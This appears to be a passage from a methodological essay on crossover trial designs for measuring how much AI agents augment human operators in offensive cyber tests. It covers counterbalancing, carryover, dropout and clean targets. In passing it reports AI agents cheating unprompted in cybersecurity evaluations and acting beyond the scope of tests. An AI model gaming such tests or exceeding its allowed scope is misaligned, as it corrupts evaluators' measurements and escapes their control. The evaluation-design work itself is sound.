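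Requiring stealth may keep targets difficult for longer. On Irregular's short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was much better at most other tasks. *AgentCyberRange* similarly found that AI systems left warning signs when they faced defences. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, but acknowledge that they are expensive and that results would depend on their skill. In a crossover, human defenders would also learn from one attempt to the next, adding their own practice effect. Automatic alarms with fixed rules avoid this, and the trial could count any attempt that sets one off as a failure.

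Other ways of defeating agents would make synergy meaningless. Macaulay and colleagues report that the top team at the Insomni'hack contest used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one was a file of about eight gigabytes, one required playing a game on a physical console, and one involved deceiving the organisers in person. An agent that can't operate a physical console fails the second of these however well it hacks, so any team that solves it shows positive synergy by construction.

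Limiting time or computing is a simpler way to adjust difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra eventually solves Zero Energy every time, but it takes a median of 15.4 hours, so at least half of its runs would fail under a four-hour limit. On its shorter tasks, AISI caps the amount of text a model can process, because success rates would otherwise be too high to measure differences. Such limits understate what an agent can do, and any synergy found under them might disappear with a larger budget. A trial that uses them should give the agent the same budget in a team as alone, and should also report the agent's success rate without the limit.

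It may also be impossible to find one target that suits both people and agents. Few operators could finish a 20-hour attack in a four-hour session, so mu_H would be close to zero on any target like The Last Ones. Researchers could still measure synergy as mu_T − mu_A, but the operators' solo attempts would not affect the result. Those who want to measure only synergy could then drop the solo condition after the pilot and give each operator a single team attempt, so they would not need a second target.

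## Setting the order of conditions and targets

Once the researchers have a matched pair of targets, they have to decide which operators get the agent first and which target each operator attacks first. If they use every combination of both orders, the 24 operators in the example trial form four groups of six.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt | Apparent gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
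| 1 | Solo on X: 40% | Team on Y: 50% | +10 |
| 2 | Solo on Y: 20% | Team on X: 70% | +50 |
| 3 | Team on X: 60% | Solo on Y: 30% | +30 |
| 4 | Team on Y: 40% | Solo on X: 50% | −10 |

The percentages are expected success rates if operators average 30% alone and 50% in a team, X is 20 points easier than Y, practice adds 10 points to any second attempt, and there is no carryover. The average gain across the four groups equals the true augmentation of 20 points, although no single group's gain does. Groups 1 and 4 have the easier target when they work alone, which takes 20 points off their gain, and groups 2 and 3 have it when they work with the agent, which adds 20. Practice adds 10 points to the gain in groups 1 and 2 and takes 10 off in groups 3 and 4. Both effects cancel in the average, as do lasting differences in skill between operators. The average is also unaffected if X teaches operators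 more than Y does, since half of the operators in each condition order start with X.

Carryover from one condition to the other doesn't cancel in this way. If working with the agent first adds 15 points to a later solo attempt, the gains in groups 3 and 4 fall to +15 and −25, and the average falls to 12.5. Counterbalancing gives solo and team work equal numbers of second attempts, but operators still bring different experience to them. Carryover cancels only if it is equal in both directions, and even then it stays in the synergy estimate. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) make the same point about learning and carryover in general in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*. Of the 67 crossover experiments they reviewed, only about 3% included carryover in the statistical model, and some researchers claimed that the design had already made such problems negligible.

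### Why two groups are not enough

Using only groups 1 and 4 would bias the estimate, because everyone would attack X solo. Using only groups 1 and 3 would give the correct average gain of 20 points. But everyone would attack X first, so the researchers could not tell the effect of practice from a difference in difficulty between the targets, and they might mistake a quirk of one target for carryover.

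In *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance*, Romano, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) asked 42 students to fix faults in two Java programs, one in a quiet room and one with loud recorded speech. The order of noise and quiet was random, but everyone worked on the same program first. The students' combined scores for the two programs differed between the two orders (p = 0.036). Romano and colleagues treated this as carryover and discarded all the second attempts, so the published result, an average score of 0.31 with noise and 0.48 without, comes from a single program. However, the combined scores would also have differed if noise hindered students more on one program than on the other. If each condition order had included both program orders, this difference between the programs could not have been mistaken for carryover.

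*SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025) describes online hacking contests that tested whether defenders can exploit attackers' biases. Each participant attempted two similar challenges per bias, one with a psychological trick built in and one without. Because the contests had only two groups of participants, each pair of challenges could cover only two of the four combinations of condition order and target order. In the analysis of one trick, with 170 participants, the challenge had a statistically significant effect on how people spent their time, while the effect of the trick fell just short of significance.

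Guarino, Kelle and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, had two scenarios and needed each one with and without the trick, which made four versions in total. An AI trial needs fewer versions because the agent is not part of the target, so the same two systems can serve all four groups.

### Assigning operators to the groups

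If the researchers assigned participants by coin toss, eight of the 12 novices might end up in groups 1 and 2, which work solo first, and only four in groups 3 and 4. If novices succeed alone 10% of the time and experienced operators 50%, the expected solo success rate would be 13 percentage points lower in groups 1 and 2. This imbalance would hardly affect the full crossover comparison, but it would badly distort a comparison of first attempts, which the researchers would have to use if carryover turned out to be large.

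Researchers can prevent this by sorting operators into strata before assigning anyone, for example by a short skills test and by whether they have used AI agents before. Skill matters because the gain may depend on it, as the trial by Aguirre and colleagues suggests. Prior AI use matters because people who already work with agents probably have less to learn from a first team attempt, so their carryover may be smaller.

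Within each stratum, the researchers assign operators in blocks of four. Each block contains every group once, in random order, so the groups stay close in size however recruitment goes. Too many strata would undo this, because each stratum can end with an incomplete block. For example, if 24 operators fall into strata of five, five, five and nine, each stratum has one operator left over after its last complete block. If all four were assigned to group 1, the groups would have nine, five, five and five members. Two levels of skill and two of AI use, which make four strata, are about as many as 24 operators can support.

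Blocks also make assignments predictable, since anyone who knows the first three assignments in a block of four can work out the last. A recruiter who knows that the next place is in group 3 might hold it for a promising candidate. Someone who takes no part in recruitment should therefore draw up the list and release one assignment at a time. Mixing blocks of four and eight also makes guessing harder.

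Operators shouldn't know their second condition during their first attempt either. In *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, Jiang and Ding (2025) assume "no anticipation" throughout their analysis, meaning that results in one period do not depend on later treatments. They consider this plausible when people don't know what they will receive next. An operator who expects to have the agent on Thursday may not try very hard on Monday. In a plain crossover, anyone who knows that everybody switches can infer the second condition from the first. The researchers could tell operators only that either attempt may or may not include the agent, but a design in which some people don't switch conceals the assignment better.

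### Balaam's design

The statistician Balaam described such a design in 1968. It adds a group that works solo twice and a group that works with the agent twice. The example trial would have six operators in each of the four sequences, three starting on X and three on Y.

The extra groups can separate explanations that a plain crossover can't. Suppose second attempts succeed 55% of the time for operators who switch to the agent and 45% for those who lose it. One possible explanation is that practice, with or without the agent, adds 15 percentage points to solo work and only 5 to team work. Another is that practice adds 5 points to both, and operators who start with the agent copy techniques that add another 10 points when they work alone.

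| Sequence | Second attempt if practice helps solo work more | Second attempt if operators copy techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Solo then team | 55% | 55% |
| Team then solo | 45% | 45% |
| Solo then solo | 45% | 35% |
| Team then team | 55% | 55% |

Only the solo-solo group's results can show which explanation is right. Under the first, the agent adds 10 points for operators who have already practised alone, and under the second it adds 20.

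Koner notes that a plain crossover has four average results, which allow three comparisons. The treatment and period effects use two, so the third can't separate carryover from a change in the treatment effect between periods. Jiang and Ding prove the stricter result that, assuming only no anticipation, a plain crossover gives an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect in the first period, but not of the effect in the second period or of carryover. Balaam's design gives unbiased estimates of all three.

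Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. With six operators per sequence and success rates near 50%, the difference between two sequences has a standard error of 29 percentage points, so the example trial couldn't detect the 10-point gap in the table. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take 50 operators per sequence, or 200 in all.

Estimating augmentation itself takes fewer extra operators. If r (the correlation between one operator's two results) is 0.5 and there is no carryover, Balaam's design needs 38 operators for a standard error of 10 points, compared with 25 in a plain crossover and 100 in parallel groups. Guo and Deng, who call it a re-randomized design, also place its precision between the other two. Balaam's design needs 43 operators if the researchers also estimate carryover and assume that it adds the same amount to later solo and team attempts. That assumption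 is doubtful here, because copied techniques should help people most when they no longer have the agent. Without the assumption, the unbiased estimate for newcomers uses only the difference between first attempts and needs 100 operators, as in parallel groups.

Balaam's design requires a larger increase in sample size in drug trials than in hacking studies. In a forum post about trials that check whether two versions of a drug are equivalent, Schütz quotes published sample sizes of 156 for Balaam's design and 39 for a plain crossover when responses are highly variable. The variance formulas predict this fourfold increase if an analysis estimates carryover and uses only changes within each person. In hacking, one pass-or-fail result is a weak predictor of the next, so comparisons between people still add useful information.

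### Longer sequences

Operators can also switch conditions more than once. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) examines a design in which one group takes two treatments in the order ABAB and the other in the order BABA. In the example trial, each operator would attempt four matched targets. At r = 0.5, 13 operators would be enough for a standard error of 10 points, but they would spend slightly more hours in total than the 25 operators in a plain crossover.

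But alternation makes the carryover problem worse. After the first attempt, every attempt follows one in the other condition, so three quarters of all attempts contain carryover, instead of half. If each attempt affects only the next one, and working with the agent adds 15 points to a following solo attempt, the estimate is 11 points too low, compared with 7.5 in the plain crossover.

Repeating some conditions helps balance carryover effects. Koner gives four sequences, ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Across these sequences, each treatment follows itself as often as it follows the other, so solo and team attempts are equally exposed to carryover from solo work and from working with the agent. Both carryover effects cancel if they affect the two conditions equally. The sequences also begin with AB, BA, AA and BB, so if operators or money ran out after two attempts, the researchers would still have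 a complete Balaam design. But four attempts take 16 hours per operator, and finding four well-matched targets may be harder than finding more people.

### Three human conditions

A trial might also compare an advisory agent, which answers questions but can't run commands, with a delegated agent, which runs them itself. With solo work, that makes three human conditions.

Rotating the conditions puts each one first, second and third once, but it doesn't balance which condition each one follows. In the orders solo–advisory–delegated, advisory–delegated–solo and delegated–solo–advisory, solo work directly follows only the delegated agent. Unless solo work came first, its results would therefore include whatever operators had just learned from the delegated agent.

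Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, worked out how many sequences are needed for every treatment to directly follow every other equally often. If the number of treatments is even, the design needs one sequence per treatment, and if it is odd, two per treatment. Four conditions therefore need four sequences, but three need six, which is every possible order. Across those six sequences, each condition directly follows each of the others twice.

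With 24 operators, four would follow each of the six condition orders. The targets complicate this because each operator now needs three. Combining the six condition orders with three rotated target orders gives 18 groups, and 18 or 36 operators would divide evenly among them, but 24 would not. With 36, the researchers could instead use all six target orders and assign one operator to each combination.

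Nobody repeats a condition in these sequences, so they provide no evidence about, for example, a second attempt with the same agent. *Change-over designs* (1970) describes how to fix this by repeating the last condition in an extra period. Researchers can then estimate treatment effects and carryover independently of each other, but here the extra period would require a fourth target and another four hours per person.

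### Starting everyone alone

Wan and colleagues at Meta had participants work alone first and then with the agent. This order keeps the agent from influencing the solo work, but any gains from practice or from what participants learned while working alone are counted as help from the agent.

The baseline plan from the earlier comparison of sample sizes fixes this by adding a solo-solo group. After everyone's first attempt, the researchers randomly choose who works alone again. Half the operators in each group should start on X and half on Y. The solo-solo group has to run at the same time as the other group because new attack techniques or a change to the targets could affect operators tested months later.

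In the earlier worked example, operators went from 30% alone to 71% with the agent, so the fixed solo-first order gave an apparent augmentation of 41 points. If a solo-solo group gains only the 6 points from practice, it reaches 36% on its second attempt, and comparing the two groups' second attempts gives an augmentation of 35 points.

That is still 10 points more than the true augmentation for newcomers, but it correctly measures how much the agent helps people who have just spent four hours working alone on a similar target. Jiang and Ding define this quantity separately, as the treatment effect in the second period given the treatment in the first. It may be the more relevant figure for a government concerned about experienced hackers who are starting to use agents, but it probably overstates the gain for novices who would turn to an agent immediately.

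The solo-solo group does not correct the comparison with the agent alone, so estimated synergy in that example stays at 21 points instead of 5. A trial in which everyone first works alone should therefore report synergy as a result for practised operators.

If researchers draw lots for second-period assignments after the first attempt, operators can't anticipate their assignment during that attempt. The researchers can also use first-attempt results as well as the skills test to form the strata, and they avoid giving second-period places to people who have already left.

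The following table compares the plans at r = 0.5, for a standard error of 10 points and four hours per attempt. It ignores differences in how much individual operators gain.

| Plan | Attempts per operator | Operators | Total hours | Condition for an unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain crossover | 2 | 25 | 200 | Carryover is equal in both orders |
| Balaam's design | 2 | 43 | 344 | Carryover affects later solo and team attempts equally |
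| Alternating sequences | 4 | 13 | 208 | Carryover is equal in both orders |
| ABBA, BAAB, AABB, BBAA | 4 | 13 | 208 | Carryover affects later solo and team attempts equally |
| Williams design, each pair of conditions | 3 | 25 | 300 | No carryover |
| Solo first, with solo-solo group | 2 | 75 | 600 | None, but the result is for practised operators |

The 24-operator trial is too small for Balaam's design or a solo-solo group to work well. The four-group crossover suits it best, provided the researchers mainly want to measure augmentation and have some reason to expect similar carryover in both orders.

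### When dropout leaves the groups unequal

Some operators will not return for their second attempt, for example because they get bored, have scheduling conflicts or lose access to the agent. Suppose four of the six people in group 4 leave and everyone else stays. Averaging the gains of the remaining 20 operators gives 26 points instead of 20, because the group with the negative gain now has too little weight. Averaging the gains within each condition order and taking the midpoint of the two averages was enough when only practice had to cancel. Here it gives 25, because the targets are now out of balance too.

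The researchers can restore the balance by averaging within each of the four groups and weighting the groups equally. The estimate returns to 20 points, but two people now determine a quarter of it, and its standard error rises from about 10 points to 12.5. Jiang and Ding derive the most precise way to combine the first-period and second-period comparisons when the two orders have different numbers of people. If results vary equally in both periods and conditions, each comparison should get half the weight, however unequal the numbers are.

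Equal weights correct for unequal group sizes but not for changes in the kind of people who remain. In Guo and Deng's example, a faulty website feature drives users away, so those who saw it first are missing from the second period. Operators may similarly leave after losing the agent. Suppose four of the 12 operators who start with the agent drop out before their solo attempt, and all four would have failed it. Including a practice effect of 10 points, the solo success rate would be 40% if all 12 stayed, but it is 60% among the eight who do. If those eight did about as well with the agent as the full 12 did, estimated augmentation falls from 20 points to 10.

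## Running the attempts without contamination

A well-balanced assignment plan still fails if the second attempt starts on a target that someone has already broken into, or with an agent that has changed since the first attempt. One operator in the example trial could follow this timetable.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday | Everyone trains on the laboratory's machines and on the agent |
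| Monday, before the session | Staff build a fresh copy of the first target with new passwords, and clear the agent and the workstation |
| Monday | First attempt |
| Monday evening | Staff archive the logs and give the operator no feedback |
| Thursday, before the session | Staff build a fresh copy of the other target, clear everything again and check the agent's version |
| Thursday | Second attempt, then an interview |
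| After the last operator has finished | Staff explain both targets and their solutions |

### Training before the first attempt

All operators should train on the agent on Friday, including those who start solo and won't need it until Thursday. If each operator trained just before the team attempt, those who started with the agent would have trained before both attempts, while the others would have worked solo without the training. Anything it taught about hacking would then improve solo results only for operators who worked solo second, which would add to lambda_T. Training everyone on Friday also avoids revealing who will get the agent first.

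Tang and colleagues showed contestants a two-minute video about the AI assistant, so contestants learned most of what they knew about it during the contest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained people more thoroughly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the first of METR's two trials that randomised developers' tasks. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor, the AI code editor METR provided, so the trainers checked live that each one could get Cursor to edit files, accept the changes and return to an earlier version.

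After that training, developers showed little sign of further learning. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks by each developer barely changed the result, and developers did no better with AI as they approached 50 hours of experience with Cursor. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and that developer worked faster with AI. But Becker and colleagues point out that long use of AI may also weaken unaided skills, which would make the AI look more helpful.

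It is therefore better to end training when an operator passes a test of specific skills than after a fixed number of minutes. The operator might have to get the agent to take over an easy practice machine, interrupt the agent halfway, correct a wrong assumption and let it continue. The practice machine should share no class of weakness with X or Y. At two hours each, training 24 operators takes 48 hours, a quarter of the time they will spend attacking the real targets.

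An afternoon's training produces competent beginners, not experienced users. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes one uplift researcher who thought that a complete novice would gain little from AI today but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that people confuse users' current performance with a model and their performance a few years after its release, when they have had time to improve. Safety decisions often depend on the later performance, which such short training can't reproduce. Researchers could get closer to it by recruiting some operators who already work with agents every day and reporting their results separately.

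### Fresh targets, clean agents

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND saw one AI model build on the progress another had left on a target, and they treated this as a warning about real attacks. If a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, an agent may get back in faster and more cheaply than benchmarks predict, and investigators will find it harder to tell who did what.

In a trial, the same behaviour distorts the measurement. Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time on a fresh target and teams succeed 55% of the time, so true synergy is 5 points. If a quarter of the agent-alone runs start on a copy where an earlier attacker left a working administrator account, and the agent succeeds in 90% of those, its average rises to 60%. Estimated synergy falls to −5 points, and the researchers wrongly conclude that adding people lowers the agent's success rate.

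Staff who delete the traces of an attack by hand may miss some, so it is safer to destroy the target after each attempt and build the next copy from a saved image. Before a session, a script can follow the intended exploit path to check that it still works, but the script also leaves traces, so staff then have to rebuild the copy.

Each copy needs its own passwords, of the same length and type so that they are equally hard to crack. An operator who hears a password from someone else then gains nothing from it. If the logs show someone trying another copy's password, the researchers also know that information has leaked.

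After archiving the logs for analysis, staff should delete the agent's conversation history, any notes or saved memories, and whatever the provider stores under the account. They should also delete the scripts, command history and browser bookmarks left on the operator's workstation. Real hackers reuse their own tools, so a reasonable rule is that operators may bring any software they had before the first attempt but nothing they wrote during an earlier attempt. Each run also needs its own sealed network, because AISI found agents acting beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs.

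### Keeping the same agent throughout

Providers can change a model without changing its name. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests during setup for a cybersecurity study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Refusals alone can slow people down. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

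Paskov and colleagues regard an update as less harmful if it affects all participants equally, because the study then still measures the effect of access to a changing system. In a crossover, however, an update can still bias the results even if everyone receives it on the same day. Suppose all the operators make their first attempt in one week and their second in the next, and an update over the weekend adds 10 points to team performance. Operators who start with the agent use the old version and succeed 50% of the time, while those who start solo use the new one and succeed 60% of the time. With a solo rate of 30%, estimated augmentation is 25 points, but the true value is 20 for the old version and 30 for the new one. A lambda_H of +10 would produce the same success rates, so the researchers might mistake the update's effect for carryover. If they had run the agent alone only on the old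 version, estimated synergy would also be 5 points too high.

Changes of this size may already have happened. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the April 2026 version, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, compared with six for the version tested in May. Two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of a real difference. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what it can do.

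Researchers should ask the provider to keep one dated version of the model available until the last session, and record the version in every log along with the agent's instructions, tools and safety settings. If the provider won't agree, they can run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, where nobody else can alter it. In AISI's tests, downloadable models lagged the best ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025. The gap later narrowed, but researchers would still learn little about the most capable agents from testing a downloadable model.

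### How many agent-alone runs to make

AISI gave recent models five runs at each of its short hacking tasks, and between 5 and 15 runs at The Last Ones, depending on the model and the budget. Five runs per task can be enough when the result is an average over many tasks, but a trial with two targets has too few tasks for that. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 first succeeded in two of ten runs on The Last Ones. AISI later reported three successes, which raised the estimated rate from 20% to 30%.

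The right number of agent runs depends on the number of team attempts, since extra runs reduce only the agent's share of the uncertainty. The table shows the standard error of estimated synergy for the 24 team attempts in the example crossover, assuming that s² is 0.25 and that the agent alone performs better than the human alone.

| Agent-alone runs per target | Total runs | Standard error of synergy |
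|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 18.8 points |
| 10 | 20 | 15.1 points |
| 24 | 48 | 12.5 points |
| 48 | 96 | 11.4 points |
| 100 | 200 | 10.8 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10.2 points |

About 50 runs per target, or four times as many runs as team attempts, gets most of the available benefit. After that, only more operators would help much. The cost depends on the target. The best agent in the hacking contest cost Tang and colleagues $96.32 for 17 challenges, and 96 runs at that average price would cost about $540. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and 96 runs at that price would cost about $16,000.

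Tang and colleagues ran their agents during the human contest. In a six-week trial, the researchers could run the agent eight times per target each week. Spreading out the runs could also reveal changes in the agent, but only large ones, because a comparison of the first 48 runs with the last 48 has a standard error of 10 points. The researchers should fix the number of runs in advance, since stopping once the agent's success rate looks convincing would bias the estimate.

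Researchers also have to check how the agent succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models cheated unprompted in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of cybersecurity test runs. If cheating had turned a failure into a success in every one of those GPT-5.4 runs, the agent's success rate would be 14 points too high and synergy 14 points too low. That is the worst case, since some of those runs may have failed despite the cheating or would have succeeded without it. The researchers should decide before the trial which shortcuts disqualify a success, such as finding a stray copy of the solution, and apply the same rule to teams, whose agent may also cheat.

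### What a gap can and cannot do

A night's sleep removes most of the fatigue from four hours of hacking, and a few days may also help an operator get over a failure. But no practical gap between attempts is long enough for operators to forget how they broke into a system.

Rest can increase the bias in estimated synergy because it removes tiredness but not the effect of practice. Suppose practice adds 10 points to a second attempt, and tiredness takes off 8 if that attempt follows on the same day. The period effect, pi, is then 2 points and adds 1 point to estimated synergy. After three days of rest, pi is 10 points and adds 5. Rest is still worthwhile, because few people want to know how well exhausted operators perform.

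A long gap between attempts causes other problems. Operators may practise, those who expect to get the agent next may try one at home, and more operators will drop out. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that the same people would perform differently six months later simply because they would be more used to language models. Mythos Preview's results changed within about a month.

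A gap of two to seven days between attempts is a sensible compromise, with the same gap and time of day for everyone. The developers in METR's first trial chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for when they had the most energy. None reported doing so, but Becker and colleagues couldn't rule it out. Fixed appointments prevent this kind of scheduling. Before the second attempt, staff should ask what hacking the operator has done since the first and whether any of it involved AI.

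### Leaks between operators and AI use in solo attempts

Operators may also learn from each other. Both targets stay in use throughout the trial, so someone who attacks X on Monday can describe it to a colleague who will attack it on Thursday. Because leaks accumulate, they help second attempts more than first ones, so their effect looks like improvement from practice. Paskov and colleagues report that the risk is highest where participants already know each other, as in classes and workplaces. Recruiting all 24 operators from one company's security team would be convenient but would increase this risk.

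Solo operators may also use AI against the rules. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere. METR checked 54 screen recordings of tasks without AI and found AI use in three (about 6%), at least one of which seemed accidental. If 6% of solo operators used an agent and did as well as teams, the measured augmentation would fall from 20 points to about 19, and if a quarter did, it would fall to 15.

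The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules and monitoring. They also suggested an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to breaking the rules. Some would remove anyone who cheated, but the operators most likely to cheat may be those who struggle most on their own. Removing them would make solo work look easier than it is. Several preferred incentives to follow the rules. In a four-hour laboratory session, a laptop that can reach only the target and approved websites should prevent most cheating, so there would be few people to remove.

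Becker and colleagues allowed search engines in tasks without AI, even though some search engines use AI in the background. A search page that opens with a generated answer gives a solo operator some of the same help as a chatbot, so researchers should either block such answers or state that the solo condition includes them.

### When people refuse to work without AI

In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers, paid $150 an hour, completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They listed their tasks before METR randomly decided which ones would allow AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had promised to complete everything they were assigned, and they nearly did. Not counting tasks they dropped for other reasons, such as difficulty, they left unfinished seven tasks that didn't allow AI and six that did. Among developers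 who left none unfinished, the slowdown was 21%, so the unfinished tasks explain little of the result.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They were paid $50 an hour and worked on more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents that could carry out whole tasks, and METR (2026) reports that the design stopped working well. Some developers declined to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they kept back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way.

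With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are those for which AI was expected to help most. It attributes their absence mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but the cut in pay probably contributed.

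*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the tasks developers submitted and 12% on those they had expected AI to shorten substantially. This difference suggests that the tasks they withheld may have had even larger gains, but nobody measured those. Developers' expectations are also an imperfect guide. In the first trial, they had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time.

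One alternative is to randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for every task or for none. METR expects this to reduce task selection, since developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But it would worsen the selection of people, because someone who would give up AI for half their work may refuse to give it up for all of it. It would also reduce statistical power.

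The loss of power could be large. Under the earlier formulas, the variance is 4s²(1 − r)/(kN) if tasks are randomised within people and 4s²[1 + (k − 1)r]/(kN) if each person stays in one condition, where k is the number of tasks per person. METR's second trial had 57 developers with about 14 tasks each. At an r of 0.2, keeping each developer in one condition would have made the variance 4.5 times as large, and METR would have needed more than 250 developers for the same precision.

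Hacking trials avoid part of this problem because researchers choose the targets, so operators can't withhold any. Randomising each operator to a single condition is therefore not needed to reduce task selection, and it can still put people off. In a crossover, everyone works alone for four hours but also gets four hours with the agent. In parallel groups, half the operators only work alone, and those who came for the agent may leave when they find out.

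Either design will miss people who refuse to hack alone. Suppose a quarter of suitable operators rely heavily on agents and would gain 50 points from using one, while the rest would gain 10. The average augmentation is 20 points, but if everyone in the first group declines to take part, the trial will measure only 10. It will also have excluded the group that matters most to a government worried about people who can attack systems only with an agent's help.

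Operators who turn up but give up early cause the opposite error. Unfinished tasks mostly dropped out of METR's comparison, but a hacking trial counts an abandoned attempt as a failure. If people in the solo condition stop trying after an hour because they dislike working without the agent, the solo success rate falls and the trial overstates how much the agent helps.

METR also proposes fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. The example trial already has fixed targets and short sessions. It should also pay well for completing both attempts and add the same bonus for success in either condition, so that solo work is worth the effort. The researchers should record how many eligible people declined, whether they did so because of the solo work, and how often they use agents. Readers will then know whom the estimate leaves out, although these records can't replace the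 missing results.

### Debriefing after the second attempt

Operators who fail an attempt will want to know what they missed, but telling them can contaminate later attempts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial that illustrates this danger. Ten people without laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure on harmless bacteria, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with only the internet. The researchers kept participants apart so that they couldn't copy each other, but an expert briefly guided those who got stuck before they made a second attempt.

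On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. Three of the six who had failed completed it on their second attempt, including two from the group without ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups fell from 40 percentage points to 20. The groups were too small to separate the effects of the guidance, practice and luck.

In the example crossover, operators who start solo fail more often, so more of any guidance given after a failure would go to people about to work in a team. This would tend to raise lambda_H and make both augmentation and synergy look too large. Until the second attempt is over, staff should answer only questions about rules and broken equipment, using a script.

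The interview on Thursday can cover outside practice, conversations with other operators and any forbidden use of AI. Staff can also ask how much the agent helped, but the answer doesn't measure the agent's effect. After METR's first trial, developers still believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had added 19%. Staff should keep the solutions secret until the last operator has finished, since anyone they debrief on Thursday may know someone who starts the following Monday.

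## Analysing the results and checking for carryover

The analysis starts with the success rate of each sequence in each period. In the worked example, operators who start alone succeed 30% of the time and then 71% with the agent, while those who start with the agent succeed 55% of the time and then 40% alone. Researchers should publish these four rates and the agent's own 50%, because almost every estimate the trial can produce combines them. They should also report separate rates for X and Y, although each would come from only six attempts.

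### Estimating augmentation

Each operator's gain is their team result minus their solo result, so it is −1, 0 or +1. The researchers average the gains within each of the four groups, then average the four group means with equal weight. In the worked example, the estimated augmentation is 28 points. With 24 operators, s² = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the standard error is 10 points and the 95% interval is 8 to 48 points.

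CONSORT is a widely used set of standards for reporting randomised trials, and Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, extend it to crossovers. They want the analysis to compare people with themselves, and they recommend a table of paired results when the outcome is pass or fail. Rounded to whole operators, the example's success rates could come from these results:

| Sequence | Succeeded both times | Only with the agent | Only alone | Neither time |
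|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo then team | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Team then solo | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

For pass-or-fail outcomes, Dwan and colleagues suggest the Mainland-Gart test, which uses only the nine operators who succeeded exactly once. If the agent made no difference, practice could still shift successes towards the second attempt, but it would do so equally in both sequences. Here, all five single successes in the solo-then-team sequence came at the second attempt, compared with one of four in the other sequence. An exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.048, while an ordinary t-test on the gains gives about 0.016. With so few operators, the choice of test matters, so the researchers should choose one before they see the results.

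A mixed model does the same job as the averages and copes better with incomplete data:

outcome = constant + a × team + p × second attempt + t × target X + u + error

The variables "team", "second attempt" and "target X" are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. The coefficients a, p and t are fixed effects, which are the same for everyone, and a is the estimate of augmentation. The random effect u is how far an operator's general level lies above or below the average. If all 24 operators complete both attempts, a equals the average gain, 28 points. The estimate of p is 13 points, rather than the true period effect of 6, because it also includes the average of the two carryovers.

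The model can include an operator who left after one attempt. This is valid if, among operators with the same sequence and recorded results, those who leave would have done as well as those who stay. Nobody can check that assumption from the data, and it fails if operators leave because they expect to do badly alone.

For success or failure, researchers usually fit a logistic version, in which the right-hand side predicts the logarithm of the odds of success. This gives an odds ratio, which is hard to interpret as augmentation. An odds ratio of 3 raises a 30% chance of success to 56%, but a 5% chance only to 14%. The researchers should therefore use the model to predict each operator's chance of success with and without the agent, on both targets and in both periods, and average the differences. With two attempts per operator, the model gives a very poor estimate of how much operators differ,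 and if one condition has no successes, its coefficient has no finite estimate. A trial of this size should therefore treat the simple average gain as the main result and the logistic model as a check.

The model can also adjust for a skills test taken before the trial. Shi and Ye prove that, in large samples, their form of adjustment never makes a crossover less precise. But the benefit is usually small, because comparing people with themselves already removes lasting differences in skill. In their HIV-prevention trial, adjustment reduced the standard error only from 4.3 points to 4.2. Adjustment helps more if skill predicts how much someone gains from the agent. It is worse to repeat the skills test before the second attempt and analyse changes in score. Dwan and colleagues discourage this kind of analysis, which can be less precise and even biased, and operators would take the second test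 after learning from the first attempt.

### Adding the agent-alone runs

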